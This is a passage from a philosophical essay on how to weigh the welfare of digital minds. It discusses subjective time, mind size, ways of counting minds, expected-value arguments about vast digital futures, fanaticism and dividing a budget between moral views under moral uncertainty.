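Shulman and Bostrom use a mind's subjective time to measure how much it gains from living longer. Mogensen, in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, argues that nobody has explained why the time an experience seems to take should matter in itself. For it to matter, there has to be a difference in the experience, not just in beliefs about time. Someone who thinks a six-minute pain lasted five minutes is no better off for the mistake.

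Mogensen considers two accounts of felt duration. The first is that time seems slow when our thoughts speed up relative to events around us. This might explain why a student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour felt that a few seconds lasted five minutes. But a toothache does not seem worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts are going faster.

On the other account, experience comes in separate frames, like a film, and time seems slower when there are more of them. More frames could make a pain worse if each lasted a fixed time and there were unconscious gaps between them, because pain would then fill more of the gaps. Mogensen points out that the pain would be worse because it filled more clock time. If a frame lasts *x* milliseconds and a gap lasts *y*, closing the gaps makes the pain at most 1 + *y*/*x* times worse. For a mind running a million times faster to suffer a million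 times as much per second, ordinary waking life would have to be almost entirely gaps.

Many people are more impressed by a thought experiment in which tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's brain during her life, and programmers later replay it as a simulation. They can run it in an hour or over decades, and it feels the same from the inside either way, so every run seems equally good for the person living it. Mogensen asks what "feels the same" means. It may mean that we can match each moment of one run to an indistinguishable moment of another. But we can do that with an unchanging one-second pain and an unchanging two-second pain, by matching each moment *t* in the short one to 2*t* in the long one, and the two-second pain is surely worse.

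A further argument is that every run performs the same computation, and the mathematical theory of computation does not specify how long each step takes. Mogensen replies that this omission is a known limitation of the theory as a model of the mind, and that we can learn little about experience from it.

A reader of *Why I'm skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, Mogensen's summary of the paper, pointed out that slowing a computer's clock only lengthens the delays between steps, and thought those delays mattered no more than time spent unconscious. If so, a fast run removes only the delays, and subjective time is a good measure after all.

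Adding up clock time also has the strange consequence that the best plan would be to run everyone as slowly as possible. At a hundredth of normal speed, an emulation needs only 10¹⁶ operations per second, so the computer in the table could run 10,000 people and produce 10,000 clock-years of happiness every year. At a millionth of normal speed, it could run 100 million people. A defender of clock time could say that experience breaks up below a certain speed, but would then have to specify that speed.

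Mogensen's view is also not certain. The summary gives a 10–30% chance that animals differ in their rates of subjective experience in a way that matters morally, and calls that estimate unstable. It concludes that people should give fast digital minds much less weight than they otherwise might. Anyone who agrees needs to know how fast the minds run to work out the value of 10⁸⁵ operations.

### Nine ways to get more from the same resources

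Digital minds' welfare per subjective year need not be close to the human level. Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes by which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, though several of them work only if particular theories of welfare are true.

Four routes to greater welfare fit almost any theory on which digital minds matter: they could reproduce quickly, cost little to sustain, run fast and come in more efficient sizes. But fast reproduction could also let a company delete its digital clerks every few weeks and replace them with a newer edition. Huge numbers of adults would then die after very short lives when they could have lived for centuries. If dying young is a serious loss, or death is bad in itself, a total that counts only the clerks' happiness will be too high.

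Two more routes matter most to hedonists, who think welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. The first is to change how often a mind feels good. Human pleasures fade because we evolved boredom, hunger and tolerance, which keep us busy, and engineers could leave these out of digital minds. They could do something similar for humans, but it might take brain surgery, and a large enough change might destroy the person it was meant to help.

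The other hedonist route is to make pleasures stronger than any human has felt. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures because an animal can lose everything to a fire in seconds, while no single meal or mating is worth nearly as much. A designed mind might feel pleasures as intense as the pain of the worst torture. The same techniques could also produce misery worse than any human has felt.

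If welfare consists of getting what one wants, designers could increase a mind's welfare by giving it wants that are very easy to satisfy, such as wanting there to be at least fourteen stars. The mind might not need to be conscious, if a preference is just whatever best explains a system's behaviour. Some philosophers say that satisfying unreasonable wants doesn't count towards welfare, and give the example of a man obsessed with counting the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. But designers could avoid this objection by making minds that want love and knowledge and can easily find both in a virtual world.

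Designers might also try to create digital minds with superhumanly strong preferences. Strength is harder to define, because the standard theory of choice measures the strength of a preference only against the same person's other preferences. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by a thousand would not change any of their choices. One solution is to give every agent's preferences equal influence, but then a digital thermostat might count as much as a person. Another is to weight preferences by bargaining power, but that comes close to saying that power makes an agent's preferences more important.

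Digital minds could also have more welfare than humans if welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whether or not they bring pleasure. A digital mind could know far more than any human, keep more friends for longer, and carry out projects too complicated for a human to plan. It could also be morally perfect from the start, while every human adult has done something wrong. Some philosophers instead think a being does well when it fulfils its own nature. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to match us at that, but are less sure what doing vastly better would mean.

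A civilisation that wanted to maximise welfare would have to decide what welfare is before it knew which minds to build, because these theories imply different uses of the same computer. A hedonist could count a mind that spent its life in bliss, wanting only for there to be fourteen stars, as a huge success. Someone who valued friendship and achievement might consider it a waste of computing power.

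### One giant mind or a hundred million tiny ones

The size of the minds may matter even more. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether a mind's welfare grows slower or faster than the computation needed to run it.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose an emulation at 10¹⁸ operations per second has a welfare of 1, and a mind with *k* times as much computing has a welfare of *k^a*. If *a* is below 1, welfare grows more slowly than cost. If *a* is above 1, it grows faster. The computer with 10²⁰ operations per second then gives these totals:

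| | 100 million tiny minds (10¹² each) | 100 human-sized minds (10¹⁸ each) | One giant mind (10²⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.5 | 100,000 | 100 | 10 |
| *a* = 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| *a* = 1.5 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Human-sized minds would be the single best choice only if something special happened near our size, such as a threshold below which minds had almost no welfare and above which extra computing added little. Shulman and Bostrom think that would be a suspicious coincidence, though it might follow from a theory that defines welfare in terms of human experience. Even if our size were ideal, our design might not be. A large part of the human cortex processes fine visual detail, yet blind people seem no less aware than sighted people and have the same moral status.

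If small minds are best, insects may already have more capacity for welfare than humanity. But there may be a minimum size. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation, in which case a computer full of tiny minds might contain very little experience. Some theories of consciousness, taken literally, set the minimum extremely low. Nobody knows the value of *a*, so the "10⁵⁸ human lives" that Bostrom's starlight could support may be far below the most welfare it could produce.

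### Counting minds, computing or welfare

Shiller distinguishes several quantities that someone counting digital minds might want to know. The number of individuals is useful for questions about votes or friendships, but in that count a tiny mind is equal to a giant one. Measuring the amount of computation avoids having to decide where one mind ends and another begins, but it doesn't show whether anyone is happy. Welfare capacity, which Caviola and Saad asked their experts about, is closer to what matters morally, but it depends on a theory of welfare and on how future minds work.

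Shiller also uses a "mindedness" score to compare systems. Each of the five traits in his definition of a digital mind gets 1, 2 or 3 points. He adds up the points, squares the sum and divides by 225, the square of the highest possible sum. A system with 10 points scores 44% and one with 7 points scores 22%, so he counts the first as about twice as minded. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another. For instance, intelligence makes a system better at pursuing its goals.

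The score is a rough guide to which systems people might take seriously as minds, not a measure of welfare. It has no negative values, so a system in agony and a system in bliss could both score 100%. Two of the traits, a distinctive personality and the ability to grow, are not usually thought necessary for welfare. Since every trait scores at least one point, a system with only a trace of each still gets 25/225, and nine such systems would add up to one with full marks. Squaring the sum is also a choice. If Shiller had cubed it, the system with 10 points would count as nearly three times as minded as the one with 7.

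### Minds without clear edges

All of this is easier if minds come in separate units, as humans do. Researchers already disagree about how to count AI systems. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) notes that one language model can hold conversations with many people at once, on chips in several data centres, and leaves open that it might host several minds of different kinds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is mainly about legal liability, describes a hypothetical AI agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to improve a computer network. It proposes counting agents by their coherent sets of beliefs and desires, so seventeen instances with a single plan might be one agent. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) counts every running instance as a separate subject, but allows that instances sharing information might form a larger whole. On that view there could be seventeen subjects, or eighteen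 if the whole is also a subject. A court deciding who should pay for damage may have good reasons to use a different number from someone worried about suffering.

Caviola and Saad considered telling their experts how to count digital minds but could not find a suitable rule. They judged that most answers would not depend much on the counting method, which is plausible for forecasts that are already uncertain by many powers of ten.

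Future minds might fit human units even less well. Suppose a digital scholar splits into 1,000 copies one morning. Each copy reads a different book, and at noon they merge into one mind that remembers them all. This could count as one continuous life or as a thousand short lives that ended at the merger. Or suppose two emulations are joined so that both feel a single toothache. We would then count one pain but two sufferers.

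Someone who adds up subjective time can ignore some of these puzzles, because the scholar's copies lived through a thousand mornings however many people they were. On other views, the number of people matters. Suppose each morning of reading is worth 0.01, and each life contributes its total welfare minus a critical level of 10. If the copies are all one scholar, whose life is already well above that level, the mornings add 10. If they are a thousand new people who each live for one morning, they subtract 9,990.

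## Deciding when the chances are small and the numbers huge

Defenders of a digital future argue that when the numbers are this large, even a small chance that digital minds matter outweighs nearly everything else. They conclude that people should care a great deal about this future even if they doubt that the minds would feel anything, doubt that creating happy lives makes the world better, and have no idea how to count the lives.

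### The 1% argument

The blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog posted *Digital minds are most of what matters* in January 2026. Its central argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If nearly all expected beings are of one type, and they have far higher expected welfare on average than other beings, then what happens to that type matters more than what happens to the others.
2. Nearly all expected beings are digital, and they have far higher expected welfare on average.
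3. So what happens to digital beings matters more than what happens to everyone else.

An expected number, in the technical sense used here, is what you get by multiplying each possible number by its probability and adding up the results. If a town has a 1% chance of a million visitors and will otherwise have none, the expected number is 10,000, even though probably nobody will come.

The post applies this to doubts about consciousness. If there is a 1% chance of a conscious digital population a quintillion (10¹⁸) times larger than the human one, the expected number of conscious digital minds is 10¹⁶ times the number of humans. The post treats doubts about population ethics the same way. If creating happy minds might be good and is otherwise neutral, creating a great many of them is very good in expectation. Someone who gave each of these claims only a 1% chance would still be left with a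 factor of 10¹⁴.

The phrase "otherwise neutral" excludes the possibility that creating the minds would be bad. But the numbered argument doesn't depend on the minds being happy. If they were equally likely to live in bliss or in misery, their expected welfare might be zero, but which life they got would still matter enormously.

An objector who is 99% sure that digital minds feel nothing therefore can't easily dismiss their value. How sure the objector has to be depends on how many digital lives there could be for each biological one. Bostrom's totals of 10⁵⁸ digital lives and 10³⁵ biological lives give a ratio of 10²³, so digital lives would outweigh biological ones unless the chance that they mattered was below 10⁻²³. But Newberry warns that Bostrom did not intend the two figures to be used as a general ratio, and the lower one counts only people living on planets. Newberry's own figures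 for the Solar System are 10²³ digital people, using 1% of the Sun's power, and 2 × 10¹⁹ biological people, using all of it, which is a ratio of 5,000. At that ratio, a 1% chance that digital lives matter puts them ahead by 50 to 1, while a one-in-a-million chance puts biological lives ahead by 200 to 1.

Even if digital minds are most of what matters, people may not be able to help them now. The post also says that a dollar given to Eleos, an organisation that works on AI welfare, might be like saving millions or billions of digital minds from torture, in expectation. That depends on how much a dollar changes the outcome, which the premises don't specify. If the fate of 10⁵⁰ minds is at stake, a dollar that improves their chances by 10⁻⁴⁰ is worth ten billion minds, but one that improves them by 10⁻⁶⁰ is worth only a ten-billionth of a mind.

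In *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds*, Birnbaum (2026) reports leaving an Eleos conference with more doubts about this part of the case. Later researchers, possibly with AI's help, may rediscover anything important that people learn now, and public sympathy for digital minds may collapse once AI takes people's jobs. But factory farming might never have become so entrenched if more people had thought about it at the start, and early rules about digital minds could last just as long. *A crux against AI sentience work for long term future* argues that it is a large mistake to infer the importance of AI welfare work from the claim that "most minds in the future will be digital", because only a very small fraction of future intelligence will probably be doing practical work such as settling space.

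### How many lives to expect

Newberry tried to estimate how many lives there will be in expectation, not just how many there could be, and arrived at about 10³⁰.

The method is to consider four scenarios, according to how far humanity spreads. In each, Newberry multiplies how long humanity lasts by how many people can live in each century. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, for instance, with 11 billion people per century, there will be about 10¹⁴ more lives. A computer model then weights the scenarios by their probabilities, which readers can change, along with the share of resources that goes to digital people. These are the totals before weighting:

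| How far humanity spreads | Biological lives | Digital lives |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |
| All the galaxies we could affect | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁴ |

10³⁰ is a cautious estimate compared with the figures in this table. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of the largest digital future would by itself give an expected 10⁴² lives.

Some of the arithmetic is wrong. To estimate how many digital people Earth could support, the main text takes 1% of 1,730 terawatts of sunlight and allows 20 watts per person. That would support about 865 billion people, but the text gives 140 trillion. A footnote gets 140 trillion by using 170,000 terawatts and 12 watts per person. The main text probably applies the 1% twice, since 1,730 is about 1% of 170,000.

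Newberry's estimate of the number of biological people in the Milky Way contains a larger mistake. It gives 10²⁵ people per century, but multiplying 2 × 10¹⁹ people per star by 10¹¹ stars gives 2 × 10³⁰. The mistake makes digital lives seem far more efficient, relative to biological ones, in the galaxy than in the Solar System.

Newberry also works through an example for an "extremely conservative reader". This reader gives humanity one chance in 10,000 of settling the Solar System and no chance of going further. The reader also expects only a trillionth of future resources to support digital people, who use resources a billion times more efficiently than biological people do. The expected numbers should be:

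- biological lives: 10²⁷ × 10⁻⁴ = 10²³
- digital lives: 10²³ × 10⁻¹² × 10⁹ = 10²⁰

The total is about 10²³, but the report gives 10²⁸. That is too high, because even if this reader were certain that humanity would settle the Solar System, the total would be only slightly over 10²⁷. The corrected figure is still a trillion times the number of people who have ever lived, so Newberry's main point still holds. But this reader expects a thousand biological lives for every digital one, so they can reject premise 2 of the 1% argument.

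### Torres's two buttons

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used a similar calculation to argue for preventing existential catastrophes, which are disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He took an estimate of 10⁵⁴ for the size of a digital future and gave it only a 1% chance of being correct. He then asked what it would be worth to reduce the risk of catastrophe by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰. He answered that it would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His numbers actually give far more:

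10⁵⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²

If the 10⁵⁴ are years of life rather than whole lives, they make up 10⁵² lives of a century each, and the answer is 10³⁰, which is still ten billion times the figure he wrote.

Torres replied in *Were the Great Tragedies of History "Mere Ripples"?* with a thought experiment in which you can push one of two buttons. One saves a billion living people from being electrocuted. The other reduces the probability of an existential catastrophe by an almost negligible amount. Bostrom's figures imply that you should let the billion die, because the second button is worth 10³⁰ lives and the first only 10⁹. The same would be true even if the second button reduced the risk by only 10⁻⁴⁰. Torres thinks a view that implies this is monstrous.

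Häggström raises a similar worry in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, which the forum post *Is existential risk a useless category?* quotes. In his scenario, the head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might conclude that it was worth killing everyone in Germany. The president would not need to believe in digital minds to conclude this. If 10¹⁴ people will otherwise live on Earth, a one-in-a-million risk to them amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than the population of Germany.

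In *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, Haydn Belfield (2021) accepts many of the criticisms of Bostrom but argues that they do not apply to newer versions of longtermism, such as the one in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* objects that Torres quotes Bostrom selectively. Bostrom did call a massacre from which humanity could recover "a small misstep for mankind", but he went on to suggest that perhaps we should regard both such a massacre and extinction as unimaginably bad.

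That makes Bostrom sound less callous, but it leaves open which button to push. A ban on killing innocent people would be enough to stop Häggström's president, but it wouldn't settle Torres's case, in which you kill nobody and only choose whom to help. To justify pushing the first button, a person has to reject either the size of the numbers or the practice of multiplying them by tiny probabilities.

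### Letting tiny chances decide

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it will always give up a large, certain benefit for a tiny chance of a good enough outcome. The standard example is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars. You think the stranger is almost certainly lying, but however low a probability you give the threat, the stranger can name enough victims to make paying look worthwhile.

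The obvious remedy, ignoring any probability below some threshold such as one in a billion, gives different answers depending on how you divide up a risk. If a factory has a one-in-100-million chance of poisoning a city over 100 days, the risk is above that threshold. But the chance on each day is about one in ten billion, so a manager who considered each day separately could always ignore the danger.

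There is also an argument for fanaticism. Most people would rather have a 99% chance of saving a million people than save 1,000 for certain. If we keep making trades like this, each time multiplying the number of people by 1,000 and the probability by 0.99, the probability falls to 10⁻²⁰ after about 4,600 trades. If every trade was an improvement, the final gamble should be better than saving 1,000 people for certain. Anyone who disagrees has to say either that one of the trades was a mistake, although it looked much like the one before, or that a series of improvements can leave us with something worse.

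A ceiling on value would explain why some of the trades are mistakes. Suppose no future, however large, could be worth more than 1,000 times as much as saving everyone now alive. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of the best possible future would then be worth less than a millionth of one life, so Bostrom's multiplication would fail and Torres's first button would be by far the better choice. But a 1% chance of that future would still be worth ten times as much as saving everyone alive, so the ceiling would not refute the 1% argument.

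One per cent is not a tiny probability. People insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. Most of the experts Caviola and Saad surveyed thought conscious computers were far more likely to be possible than not. *Why digital minds could be a big deal* suggests that some AI systems may deserve a degree of moral consideration "even if only as a precaution". That is a reasonable response to a 1% chance, and accepting it doesn't require fanaticism. The tiny probability usually appears later in the argument, as the chance that a particular donation or law will change what happens to minds in other galaxies.

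### If the danger never ends

Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that writers have exaggerated the value of reducing existential risk. He begins with a calculation by Bostrom that leaves out digital minds and space settlement. If 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 10⁸ lives in expectation.

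One of Thorstad's complaints is about what "risk" means here. To get 10¹⁶ lives from a billion people per century, humanity has to last ten million centuries, so the relevant risk is that of dying out at any time in the next billion years. Cutting that total risk by even a millionth of a percentage point would require humanity to have at least one chance in 100 million of lasting that long. For that, the risk has to stay below about two in a million per century. Newberry cites Ord's estimate of about 17% for the next century alone.

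Thorstad also objects that these calculations ignore the dangers that come later. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and we can reduce it by *d*, but only in this century. The expected gain is

*d* / *r* centuries of human life

If *r* is 20% and we reduce it to 19% for this century, we gain a twentieth of a century on average. With ten billion people per century, that is 500 million lives, which is a lot but far fewer than 10³⁰. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain us only one century on average, because the next century would be just as dangerous. On these assumptions, reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ is worth less than a billionth of a life, so we should push Torres's first button.

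Defenders can answer that humanity may be going through an unusually risky period, after which better institutions, or settlements around many stars, will make it very hard to destroy. Thorstad finds this assumption questionable. But if it has even a 1% chance of being true, and 10⁵² lives would follow, Bostrom's calculation gives 10³⁰ again. Doubt about lasting safety would make the first button the better choice only if the chance of such safety were below 10⁻²³, and it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure. Thorstad's corrections therefore matter most to people who already refuse to base decisions on tiny chances. For everyone else, they mean that nearly all the value depends on humanity becoming safe for good, so surviving one dangerous century is worth much less if the next will be no safer.

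### If we are already simulated

In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, Tomasik (2016) accepts that advanced civilisations could run vast numbers of digital minds, but argues that this also makes helping people and animals now more valuable.

Some of those civilisations might simulate planets like ours, perhaps to study how space settlement begins. If so, there may be many simulated copies of you for each biological one, and they will all make the same choices as you. All your copies help their neighbours when you help yours, but only the biological copies can do much to improve the distant future, because most simulations would end long before then.

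Tomasik compares the value of helping in the long term, *L*, with the value of helping in the short term, *S*:

*L* / *S* = (*T* × *D*) / (*E*/*N* + *F*)

Here is what the letters mean, with his rough estimates:

- *T* is how much more it matters to influence a given amount of future experience than the same amount now, because future experiences may be more intense and easier to control. He uses 10⁴.
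- *D* is a discount for how hard it is to influence the distant future. He uses 10⁻³, partly because later generations may undo our work.
- *E*/*N* is the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, divided by the amount in the far future. It might be 10⁻³⁰.
- *F* is the share of all future experience that takes place in detailed simulations of planets at our stage. He uses 10⁻⁶.

If nobody ever runs such simulations, *F* is zero and long-term work is 10³¹ times as valuable as short-term work. If *F* is 10⁻⁶, it is only 10⁷ times as valuable. Making the future larger hardly changes the 10⁷ figure, because a larger future also contains more simulations of us.

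Tomasik's conclusion is modest, since long-term work still wins by a factor of ten million if his inputs are right. With his values for *T* and *D*, it would win by a factor of ten even if simulations like ours contained all future experience. Short-term work wins only if *T* × *D* is smaller than *F*, as it would be if future experiences mattered no more than present ones (*T* = 1), *D* was a thousandth, and *F* was a hundredth. He stresses that his numbers are rough and that the answer could easily change.

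A defender of long-term work might reply that we may not be in a simulation, and that even a small chance of influencing 10⁵² lives is enough to favour such work. Tomasik answers that this treats you as only one of your copies. If your choice settles what they all do, a small chance that there are astronomically many of them makes short-term help astronomically valuable too. Even if the chance that civilisations run such simulations were just 1%, the advantage of long-term work would rise only from 10⁷ to about 10⁹.

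Someone who thinks that repeated experiences add little value is harder to answer. On that view, your copies would be helping near-copies of the same neighbours, while the far future might contain a great variety of minds. Tomasik rejects this view, partly because of Bostrom's argument about an infinite universe. But anyone who hopes for 10⁵⁸ digital lives can't dismiss Tomasik's argument on the grounds that simulated people feel nothing.

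### Sharing a budget between moral views

Most people who think about these questions are unsure which moral view is right. Suppose a foundation has $100 million. It could save 20,000 people alive today, at $5,000 each. Or it could fund a project that raises the probability of 10⁵⁸ happy digital lives by 10⁻²⁰ and does nothing for present people. The trustees are 99% confident in a person-affecting view, on which those digital lives give them no reason to act, and 1% confident in an impersonal view, on which every happy life counts.

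The trustees could multiply the value each view gives a project by their confidence in that view. This is the reasoning behind the claim that creating happy minds "might be good, might be neutral". Both views count the 20,000 people. The digital project is worth 10³⁸ lives on the impersonal view and nothing on the other, so its expected value is 10³⁶ lives. It therefore gets all the money, and would even if the trustees' confidence in the impersonal view fell to one in a trillion.

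This method assumes that a life is worth the same on both views, but the views do not supply a common scale. Tomasik mentions a related difficulty, the two-envelopes problem. Suppose you think it equally likely that a digital mind matters as much as a human and that it matters a hundredth as much. If the unit is the worth of a human, a digital mind is worth 0.505 of a human on average. If the unit is the worth of a digital mind, a human is worth 50.5 digital minds on average, so a digital mind is worth only about a fiftieth of a human. The result depends on the unit, even though the facts and probabilities are the same.

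The trustees could avoid this by rescaling the views so that each has the same amount at stake, say one point between its best and worst options. The first project then scores 0.99 and the second 0.01, so all the money goes to people alive today.

Or they could divide the money in proportion to their confidence. This resembles a moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which more plausible views get more seats. Tomasik thinks that if some seats in your moral parliament go to views on which simulated people matter, those views should have some influence on what you do.

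| Method | People alive today | Digital future |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected lives | $0 | $100 million |
| Rescale the views, then maximise | $100 million | $0 |
| Divide by confidence | $99 million | $1 million |

If the foundation divides its money this way, it saves 19,800 people and raises the probability of the digital future by 10⁻²², assuming that a hundredth of the money has a hundredth of the effect. The shares would stay the same if someone discovered another trillion galaxies. If the trustees' confidence in the impersonal view fell to one in a trillion, the digital project would get a hundredth of a cent. Dividing the money is therefore much less fanatical, but it also ignores information that seems relevant, because the impersonal view would get the same $1 million whether 10⁵⁸ lives were at stake or ten. And some choices can't be divided, such as whether to launch a dangerous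 machine.

Bargaining between the two views might work better than a fixed division, because distant galaxies matter little on the person-affecting view but more than anything else on the impersonal view. Shulman and Bostrom's proposal to leave humans 0.01% of the world's resources is a bargain of this kind. A commenter on *Digital minds are most of what matters* also suggested that humans and digital minds could both come close to their maximum happiness by sharing, if extra resources bring each of them less and less. The commenter thought people would accept this far more easily than being told that only digital minds matter.

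The two views would still compete for the foundation's money, because on the impersonal view distant galaxies have value only if somebody survives to settle them. But some projects can be worth funding on both views. If the $100 million could reduce the risk that everyone dies this century by one in 100,000, it would save an expected 80,000 of the eight billion people now alive. That is four times as many as the foundation could save at $5,000 each, so even trustees who gave digital minds no weight should choose to reduce the risk.
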